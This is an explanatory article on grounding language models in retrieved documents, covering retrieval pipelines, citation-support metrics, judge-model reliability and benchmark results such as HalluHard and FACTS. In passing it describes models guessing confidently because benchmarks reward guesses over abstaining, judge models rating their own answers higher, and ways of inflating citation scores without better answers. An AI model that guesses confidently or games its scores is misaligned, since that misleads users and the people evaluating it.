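# Grounding language models in retrieved documents: how useful the answers are, and how to measure whether users trust them too much or too little

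## What are grounded answers, and why were they expected to be useful?

Grounding means giving a language model documents and having it answer from them. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Without documents, a model answers a factual question from what it learned in training. A grounded model also has text to work from, such as web pages, a company's manuals or a contract the user has uploaded. It usually cites that text so that readers can look up where a statement came from. The usual form of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages and adds them to the model's input before it writes its answer.

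"Grounded" refers to the technique used to produce an answer. A grounded answer can still be wrong, and the pages it cites may not support it.

### Answering from memory

Researchers call what a model can state from training alone its parametric memory, after the parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) listed three drawbacks of this memory in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*: it is hard to expand or revise, it is hard to tell where a prediction came from, and the model may "hallucinate", meaning it may produce plausible statements that are false or unsupported.

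The first drawback is that the model has no information from after its training ended. Correcting a fact that has since changed takes more training.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains invented answers partly by statistics and partly by how models are graded. In one example, a leading open model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Nothing about a person's name predicts a birthday, so a model can't work the date out from a pattern. It must have seen the date in its training text, where many such facts appear only once. The analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should, after initial training, get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Grading adds to the problem because most benchmarks, the standard tests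 developers use to compare models, give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore outscores one that answers "I don't know", so developers who tune models for these tests end up encouraging guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs.

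Answers that a model gives from its training alone are also hard to check. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) called the models of the day "dilettantes", largely because they could not point to documents that would justify what they wrote. A birthday recalled from training looks the same as an invented one, so a reader who doubts it has to search for the answer themselves, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

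### One question through a retrieval system

Suppose a town puts an assistant on its website, and a visitor types: "What time does the museum shut on Sundays?"

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software first splits the town's documents into short passages, so that it can later give the model only the relevant lines instead of the whole site. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's commercial file search tool splits documents by default into pieces of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring pieces overlap by 400 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one piece usually appears whole in the next.

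The software then indexes the passages, often in two ways. A keyword index records which passages contain which words. A semantic index uses a second neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. If a user asks when the museum shuts and its page says only "closes at 4 pm", a pure keyword search could miss the page. OpenAI gives the example of a query about the moon landing. The most relevant sentence shares no words with the query, so its keyword similarity is 0%, but its semantic similarity is 65%. A sentence about a delicious moon cake has a keyword similarity of 40% and a semantic similarity of 28%.

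The system may first rewrite the question into something easier to search for, such as "museum Sunday closing time". It turns the query into a vector too and looks for the passages with the closest vectors. The system of Lewis and colleagues measured closeness by the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A reranker, usually a slower and more accurate model, then puts the passages in order of relevance. For the museum question, the top three might be the current opening hours, a page of ticket prices and an old leaflet.

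The system next builds the prompt, the text that the model receives, from the best passages, the question, and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. OpenAI's tool adds at most 20 passages by default. The model then writes one token at a time, as usual, and nothing in the procedure stops it from using its parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues saw this when their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

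The citations come last. Google's search tool for developers returns the answer with annotations that each link a span of text to a web address. In Google's example, a sentence saying that Spain won the Euro 2024 football tournament links to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence links to UEFA. An annotation lets readers click through to the page but doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence.

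### Fixed collections, the live web and research agents

The town's assistant searches a fixed collection of documents. The collection's owner chose them, can correct them, and can check what they say. But the collection covers only some topics, so it may not contain an answer to a question about trains to the next town.

Live web search removes that limit and brings in pages that nobody has vetted. The model also decides whether a question needs a search, according to both OpenAI's developer guide and Google. An assistant that can search may therefore still answer from parametric memory, without any sources, and the user has to notice when it does.

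Research agents repeat the cycle of searching and reading many times. The model runs a search, opens a page, looks for a phrase in it, and uses what it has read to write the next query. According to OpenAI's *Deep research* guide, such a task can take tens of minutes. The result is typically a long report with more statements than a reader is likely to check. OpenAI's inline citations cover only the most relevant references, and the full list of addresses the model consulted is often longer.

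### From a Wikipedia index to a search page

The idea of answering questions with the help of a text collection is older than language models. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, combined machine learning with an external store of knowledge. What Lewis and colleagues contributed in 2020, besides the name retrieval-augmented generation, was a general recipe for joining a search component to a model that writes free text, and for training the two together. Their version did not put all the passages into one prompt. It worked out how likely an answer was given each passage separately, and then weighted the results by how relevant each passage seemed:

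p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum covers the few passages that the search ranked highest. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions people had asked Google, the RAG system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. A model without documents matched it 34.5% of the time, even though it had 11 billion parameters and the RAG system's writing component had only 400 million.

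The next step was to have systems cite their sources. Metzler and colleagues, at Google Research, wanted a system that would link each statement of fact to a source, as a well-made Wikipedia entry does. Later that year Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search with Bing through typed commands, quote extracts from the pages it opened, and write an answer from those extracts. They wanted the quotations mainly so that the people they had hired to grade the answers could judge accuracy without doing their own research. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, described GopherCite, a DeepMind system whose software restricted its quotations to text that appeared word for word in the source, so it could not invent them. GopherCite could also abstain, or decline to answer, when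 a scoring model rated its best attempt too low.

Within a few years, grounded answers were an ordinary part of web search. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, had more than two billion users by October 2025, according to Storyboard18's *AI overviews and AI mode are dramatically improving Search* (2025).

### Three promises

The case for all this rests on three promises, each of which answers one of the drawbacks of parametric memory.

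Grounding should give current facts, because replacing a document is easier than retraining a model. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018. They asked the model who held each office, giving it either a 2016 or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. It named the right person about 70% of the time when the copy matched the year in question, and at most 12% of the time when it didn't. Swapping the copy therefore updated the answers without any retraining. But because the answers followed the documents so closely, an outdated document can also produce an outdated answer.

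Grounding should also reduce the number of facts that models make up. A birthday that appeared only once in the training data, or never, may be in a retrieved passage, where the model only has to copy it. When Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, they rated the RAG system's clue as more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the ungrounded model's in 7.1%. But Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis also covers models with search. If the search finds nothing, grading that rewards guesses still gives the model an incentive to guess.

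The last expected benefit was that readers could check the answers. Nakano and colleagues argued that it is much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and that people agree with one another more about the former. Menick and colleagues added that a short quotation is more useful for checking than a bare web address, which leaves the reader to find the relevant line.

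Google now offers developers all three in similar terms, but its guide recommends citations as a way to "build user trust", which is a different aim from making answers checkable. Links can raise trust in an answer even if nobody opens them or they lead to the wrong pages.

### Correct and supported

An answer is correct if it is true, and supported if the cited source backs it. It can be either one without the other. Suppose the museum closes at 4 pm on Sundays. The opening-hours page gives that time, the old leaflet gives 5 pm, and the ticket-price page doesn't list hours.

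| Answer | Cited document | Correct? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pm | Opening hours | Yes | Yes |
| 4 pm | Ticket prices | Yes | No |
| 5 pm | Old leaflet | No | Yes |
| 5 pm | Opening hours | No | No |

A visitor who opens the cited document will catch the mistake in the last row. In the ticket price example, checking the document will make the visitor doubt a correct answer. The leaflet example is the worst, because checking the citation makes the visitor more confident in a wrong answer, when the museum is in fact shut at half past four.

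Menick and colleagues found that answers from their system, GopherCite, could be supported by a quotation without being true. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out popular misconceptions, and had people rate the same answers in two ways. Raters who saw the quotations judged 59.3% of the answers to be both plausible and supported. Raters who saw the answers alone, next to lists of right and wrong ones, judged 22.2% to be both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, the system replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The gap would be narrower on ordinary questions, which aren't chosen to mislead. But part of the cause is general, because a system that must quote something is at a disadvantage when the truth is so obvious that few web pages state it, such as the fact that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

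Even a citation that supports a correct answer may have played no part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from parametric memory, and then attaches a document that agrees. This is harmless in Berlin's case, but it means that a good citation is weak evidence that the model used its documents.

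### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's belief or attitude that an answer, or the system behind it, is dependable. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) ties trust to the belief that the information is credible and factually correct, and distinguishes it from usefulness. A reader may find a tidy summary useful for a quick overview but not trust it enough to base an important decision on it. Reliance is what the user does, whether that is accepting an answer, acting on it or rejecting it. Trust and reliance do not always match. An employee with a deadline may paste in an answer they doubt, and a lawyer who trusts a tool completely may still look up every case because the court requires it.

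Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the user. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides it into factuality, robustness, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Users cannot observe most of these directly, so they go by cues such as fluency, layout and the presence of links. Łajewska and Balog found that many people trusted the worse of two answers when it was clearer or offered more practical advice.

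A system's usefulness depends both on its accuracy and on whether users accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. If an assistant gets 90 answers in 100 right, a user who accepts all of them acts on ten errors, which is overreliance. A user who rejects all of them loses 90 correct answers, which is underreliance. A user who checks every answer saves little time.

Before such systems reached the public, Nakano and colleagues wrote that WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3 but that its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. They added that people already tend to defer to automated systems. A more accurate system can therefore leave its users worse off. If an assistant makes 20 errors in 100 answers and a wary user catches 15, the user accepts the other 5. If a later version makes only 10 errors but adds citations that persuade the user to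 stop checking, the user accepts all 10.

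## How do researchers check an answer against its sources?

To count the errors in a grounded answer, an assessor splits it into atomic claims (single statements that can be checked on their own), checks whether the passage cited for each claim supports it, and adds up the results. Suppose the town's assistant writes "The museum closes at 4 pm on Sundays, and children get in free" and cites the opening-hours page. The page gives the closing time but not ticket prices, so it supports only one of the two claims. The answer scores one out of two if the assessor grades each claim separately, but zero if the assessor grades the sentence as a whole.

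People did the early assessments, but many current benchmarks use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. A published score therefore depends on the scoring rules and on how accurately the judge applies them.

### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined "attributable to identified sources", the standard that later scores build on. A statement meets it if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement when it is prefaced by "According to this source". In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the paragraph never mentions his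 age.

A source can support a statement even if the reader has to reason from one to the other, and people may differ on how much reasoning to allow. In a harder example, a source lists the running times of three films, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy is 558 minutes long. To accept it, a reader must add up the times, know that those three films make up the trilogy, and assume that the figure refers to the cinema versions.

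Some statements can't be checked without their context. To check "He was 25 years old", a reader needs to know who "he" is and which year the sentence refers to. Annotators following the standard first decide whether they can understand a statement in its context, and only then whether the source supports it. Software that splits an answer into claims has to keep that context with each claim.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality out of the test, since they thought other measures should cover them. For example, "According to the old leaflet, the museum closes at 5 pm" passes if the leaflet gives that time, even if the museum's hours have since changed.

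### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this test into two scores for search assistants:

citation recall = supported statements ÷ statements that need support

citation precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations

If an answer has 10 statements that need support and 8 of them have it, its recall is 8/10, or 0.80. If the answer contains 12 citations and 9 of them support the sentence they follow, its precision is 9/12, or 0.75. The F1 score, which combines the two as their harmonic mean, is 0.77.

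A system can easily raise either score while lowering the other. A system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision. An answer with one correctly cited sentence and nine uncited ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10.

Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted statements a system makes about itself and questions it asks the user.

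A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does so alone. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Both citations count, because the two pages support the whole sentence only when taken together.

Thirty-four trained annotators did all this, spending about four minutes on each cited answer. Three annotators assessed each answer in a sample of 250, and pairs of them agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgment.

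In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the procedure in a benchmark called ALCE. They replaced the annotators with an entailment model, which is trained to determine whether one text follows from another. To measure recall, the software joins all the passages cited for a sentence and uses the model to check whether the sentence follows from them. To measure precision, it checks each citation of a supported sentence. A citation fails if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations together still do.

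The two versions of precision can give different results. Suppose the cycling sentence cites two pages on heart health and one on cholesterol. All three citations count under the rule of Liu and colleagues, so precision is 3/3. Only the cholesterol citation counts under ALCE's rule, because each heart page makes the other unnecessary, so precision is 1/3.

When Gao and colleagues compared the entailment model with human labels, it was right 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. It could not recognise partial support, which lowered its precision scores. They also found two ways a system could do well on ALCE's citation scores without giving better answers. The first is to copy the top search result and cite it, which earns almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also measures fluency and compares answers with reference answers. The second is to choose answers by the score itself.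 When a system wrote four drafts and kept the one with the best automatic recall, its recall was 83.9% by ALCE's measure and 79.3% according to human assessors. Without that selection, the figures were 75.3% and 74.7%.

Both groups scored whole sentences. Liu and colleagues did so for simplicity, because linguists have no agreed definition of a claim. But a sentence can contain more than one claim. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims and two citations, where one source supports both claims and the other supports only the second claim. Sentence-level scoring marks the citation to the less complete source as redundant, although a reader would find it reasonable. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), later work has moved towards scoring atomic claims, and some researchers have proposed replacing entailment models with general language models.

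### One error fails the answer

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that doesn't use citations. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. A judge model reads the whole answer and passes it only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

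Requiring every claim in an answer to be supported is much stricter than measuring the share of claims that are supported. If each claim had a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims would pass only 67% of the time. A model with a FACTS score of 67% may therefore be making claims that are nearly all supported by its sources.

Strict scoring also rewards a model for writing very little. Asked to summarise the main reasons for a fall in revenue, a model could reply: "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this answer, but the answer is useless to the person who asked. FACTS therefore starts by checking whether the answer addresses the request, and counts an answer that doesn't as inaccurate. The original version disqualified an answer only if three judges agreed. The check lowered scores by 1%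 to 5% and swapped the top two models.

Jacovi and colleagues used judge models from three companies because models tend to favour their own writing. In their data, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the procedure and prompts but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The score before disqualifications is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

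### Search snippets or the full source

When an answer draws on the open web, the judge has to find the evidence itself. One widely used tool for this is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024 with the LongFact benchmark. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, SAFE breaks an answer into individual facts and checks each one against Google search results. A model writes a query, reads the short extracts under the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the fact.

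SAFE checks claims against extracts from search results and doesn't open the pages themselves. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that relying on extracts works for facts found in any encyclopedia but not for details in a table, a footnote or the middle of a technical paper. SAFE may reject a true claim if the extract leaves out the relevant sentence, or accept a false one if the extract is ambiguous.

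For their own benchmark, HalluHard, they built a judge that reads the sources. In its questions on law, research and medicine, it works in four steps:

1. A model extracts atomic claims that come with a citation. The benchmark scores up to five per answer.
2. Another model searches for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. Software downloads web pages and PDFs, cuts them into blocks, and keeps roughly the 1,500 most relevant words.
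4. A judge model gives separate verdicts on whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. If the judge can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support the claim. In one example, an answer cites a real paper on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation details are right, but SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the reference exists would miss this error. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) also treats whether a source exists and whether it supports a claim as separate questions.

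To test the judge, two postgraduate students extracted and labelled the claims in ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours and produced about 120 claims.

| Who agreed with whom | The source exists as cited | The source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
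| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Reading the full text seems to help, but the evidence is limited. The gap between HalluHard's judge and SAFE is about seven claims, all from one subject area. Of the cases that only their judge got right, Fan and colleagues attributed half to SAFE not having the relevant text. In one, the claim was about a detail of particle physics, but SAFE had found only extracts describing a general review of the subject. The remaining cases depended on how closely a claim's wording had to match the source, which was also the main thing the two students disagreed about.

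In a second test, a human annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of the verdicts on the reference and 86% of those on the content. People may be more likely to agree with a verdict if they see it before forming their own.

These procedures produce figures that look alike but measure different things:

| Procedure | What it scores | What it checks against | A statement with no citation |
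|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | Sentences | The cited pages or passages | Counts as unsupported |
| FACTS Grounding | Whole answers | The document in the prompt | Gets the same check as any other |
| SAFE | Atomic claims | Search extracts | Gets the same check as any other |
| HalluHard (law, research, medicine) | Atomic claims | The text of the cited source | Isn't scored |

A HalluHard rate of 30% means that, of the cited claims HalluHard could check, 30% failed. The rate doesn't cover sentences the model left uncited.

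### How reliable are judge models?

Judges do well when they compare a short claim with a short passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested a judge on 70 clinical claims, each paired with a word-for-word quotation. The judge agreed with one annotator 91.4% of the time and with another 88.6%.

Long research reports are harder to check. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a judge model agreed on whether a claim was fully supported for only 69% of claims. They agreed on 75% of individual citations. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge model had accepted a claim that the researchers marked as not fully supported. Some of the claims were unclear. When one system's claims were removed, agreement rose to 75% for claims and 81% for individual citations.

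Judges also differ in strictness. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators and found agreement of 80.4% to 95.0%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, mostly for slight overstatement, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient. A system's score can therefore change when a benchmark changes its judge, even if the answers stay the same.

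The human labels also contain mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human and model judges on answers from 45 systems. The judges disagreed mainly about partial support, but the humans had also missed supporting sentences in the middle or at the end of a passage.

Similar average scores can hide such disagreements. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluated an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. Human raters gave its answers an average of 1.632 out of 2 for groundedness, and a judge model gave them 1.667. But the two often differed on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was higher in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), where a judge that sorted citation failures into types reached a kappa between 0.79 and 0.88 against the majority view of three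 annotators.

How often a judge agrees with human raters can be a misleading measure when most answers are grounded. Cheng and colleagues tested the current FACTS judges on 320 answers with human ratings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. But about 79% of the answers were grounded, so a judge that passed every answer would have matched 79% of the ratings. For this reason, they chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded answers and GPT-5 passed 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed 42 grounded answers, so its errors nearly canceled out and it passed 245 answers in total, compared with the human raters' 252.

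### Judge errors when failures are rare

Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out only at certain error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relationship. For unsupported claims, it is:

measured rate = true rate × share of unsupported claims caught + (1 − true rate) × share of supported claims wrongly flagged

If a judge catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, it will flag 39% of the claims from a system where 40% are unsupported, which is close to the true rate. If a better system makes only 20 unsupported claims in 1,000, the judge will catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. The measured rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and most of the flagged claims are supported.

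Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that dates from 1978. In the example, it subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate: (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. But researchers have to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates from a sample that people have labelled. If they had estimated the false-alarm rate at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 0.8% instead of 2%. In a sample of 100 supported claims, one more false alarm would make that difference. As systems improve, researchers need more human labels to measure the improvement.

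A judge may also grade one model's answers more accurately than another's, which can distort a comparison between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark biology answers from two small models as right or wrong. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.53 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.18 on those of Gemma 3 12B. If researchers estimate a judge's error rates on one model and apply them to both, the correction can rank the wrong model higher. This happened in the biology test, and the error bars made the wrong ranking look reliable. The test measured correctness, but the same arithmetic applies when judges check citations.

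### What a perfect judge would miss

Some errors would go undetected even if the judge never made a mistake. An answer that repeats the old leaflet's closing time and cites the leaflet has a citation recall and precision of 1, although the time is wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their scores, writing that "verifiability is not factuality". SAFE searches more widely, so it might catch the error, but only if its search results are more up to date than the leaflet.

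Conversely, if the assistant gives the right closing time but cites the ticket-price page, it scores zero on both citation measures. HalluHard's judge should fail the claim and SAFE should pass it, and both would be correct under their own rules. A high rate of unsupported claims therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of false ones.

Omissions are the hardest to detect because there is no claim to check. Suppose the opening-hours page also lists a closure for the whole of January. The answer "The museum closes at 4 pm on Sundays" is fully supported, but it would mislead someone planning a January visit. The FACTS check for answers that ignore the request probably wouldn't catch this, since the answer addresses the question directly. ALCE can detect some omissions because one of its question sets includes lists of the short answers that a complete response should contain. But someone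 has to write these lists in advance, which isn't possible for every question people ask a search assistant.

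## How much more accurate are models when they can search?

Turning on web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on the HalluHard benchmark from 60.0% to 30.2%. GPT-5.2's rate fell less, from 53.8% to 38.2%. Fan and colleagues, who published these results in February 2026, compared only these two models because the open models had no built-in search and the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini returned. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models, so these rates don't describe current assistants.

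HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. The night before the alleged crime, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model has to say whether the witness may testify to this. After each of the first two answers, another model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns.

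In law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues tested 100 of the 250 questions to limit the cost. They told the models to cite a source for every factual statement, so that the judge could check it. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checked them for software packages and functions that don't exist, and failed any answer that contained even one.

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
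|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The averages mix two units, because the coding row is a percentage of answers and the other rows are percentages of claims. Without coding, the average falls from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2 when the models can search.

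Search improved these models' scores more than switching to a stronger model did. With both models in their slower "thinking" mode and without search, GPT-5.2 scored 11 points better than GPT-5. Adding search improved GPT-5.2 by 15.6 points. Opus 4.5 scored 19.5 points better than Haiku 4.5, a weaker model in the same family, and search improved Opus 4.5 by 29.8 points.

All these rates cover whole conversations. In the three subjects with citations, the error rates tended to rise from one turn to the next, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. In the research conversations without search, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answers reappeared later. Someone who asks a single question would probably see fewer errors than the table suggests.

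### Law and coding

GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding, but neither result is good evidence that search does harm. When Fan and colleagues changed how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, its legal score without search varied by more than the difference search made. The score was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. In coding, about 20 more of Opus's 600 answers failed with search than without. Chance could explain this difference, and 13 of the 20 extra failures were in one programming language, Elixir.

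Search also had less room to improve accuracy in law, because without it both models made far fewer unsupported claims about law than about research or medicine. Reasoning seems to have mattered more for GPT-5.2 in law. Without search, its rate of unsupported claims fell from 46.4% with reasoning switched off to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting.

### Sources that don't exist and sources that don't support the claim

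For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report missing sources and unsupported content separately, but their figures overlap, because a claim that cites an invented paper usually fails on content too. Subtracting the reference failures from all failures gives the share of claims that cite a real source without its support:

| Research questions | Source doesn't exist as cited | Source is real but doesn't support the claim | Claim is supported |
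|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference failures for both models. It also halved the share of claims for which Opus cited a real source that didn't support the claim, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. Even so, far more of GPT-5.2's citations were to real papers when it could search, and the proportion of those that failed to support the claim fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, that proportion fell from 74% to 24%.

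Some of the difference between the two models may come from the sources they chose. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open.

With search on, 88% of GPT-5.2's remaining failures and 76% of Opus's involve a source that exists. A reader who checks only whether a cited paper is real will therefore miss most of the errors.

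### Citing from memory

HalluHard's comparison probably exaggerates how much search improves the facts in an answer. Fan and colleagues asked for citations even when the model couldn't search. The judge's instructions require every detail of a citation to match, so a model without search might state a true fact but fail because it misremembered the year of the paper the fact came from. If nobody had asked for citations, the model could have stated the same fact without citing a paper.

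A claim that slightly overstates a paper's finding fails, just like one with no basis at all. The fall from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions therefore means that Opus supplied many more citations that a reader could use to check its claims, not that 84% of what it wrote from memory was false.

### Medical guidelines

Search helped both models most in medicine. Fan and colleagues collected guidelines from bodies such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, and used only those public before 2023. A model then turned them into written-exam questions. One asks for the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment, including how they work, what they typically target and how this affects their use.

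Search reduced the share of claims that failed the check by 25 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 56 for Opus 4.5. The conditions favoured search, because official guidelines are public and the answer to each question is in one of them. Even so, 29.2% of the claims Opus 4.5 made with search failed, so a doctor would still have had to check its answers against the guidelines.

The test did not measure whether the unsupported claims were medically wrong or would have harmed a patient. A wrong dose and an imprecise description of a drug's mechanism each count as one failed claim. The questions also came from guidelines rather than patients, whose problems may not fit any single document.

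### Short factual questions

Models with search are close to the highest achievable score on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite scores of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with search. They put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%, so even a perfect system might score only about 97%. A newer model could therefore improve on GPT-5's score by only roughly two points.

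On some topics, models hardly need search. LongFact, published with the SAFE fact-checker, is a set of questions that call for long answers about subjects many web pages cover. Without browsing, the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact can be as low as about 1%. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate without search was 64.8% in thinking mode. The two benchmarks use different judges and only HalluHard requires citations, so the topics don't account for the whole gap. Still, a company could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of about 1% for a model that fails most of the checks on a harder test.

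Search should therefore help most with facts that are easy to find online but too rare in the training data for the model to have learned. It can do little for questions that the model already answers correctly or that no available page answers.

### Memory, search and supplied documents

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models on memory, search and supplied documents for the FACTS Leaderboard, which they published in December 2025. The table gives the percentage of accurate answers for eight of them:

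| Model | Memory | Search | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 | 43.1 |

All 15 models scored higher on search than on memory, but this is not a controlled comparison, because each test uses different questions. The memory test has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, and Cheng and colleagues kept only those that were difficult for a group of open models. The documents test uses long answers, and an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's similar scores on memory (63.2) and search (63.9) don't mean that search was useless, and GPT-5's lower score on documents than on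 search doesn't mean that it would do better if it ignored the documents.

Comparing models within a column is safer. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini by 40 points on memory but by only 10 on search. Grok 4 beat Grok 4 Fast by 43 points on memory and by 8 on search. We would expect this if search lets a smaller model look up facts it never memorised. The choice of questions may also have widened the gap on memory, because Cheng and colleagues had removed many questions that open models could answer, and small commercial models can often answer those too.

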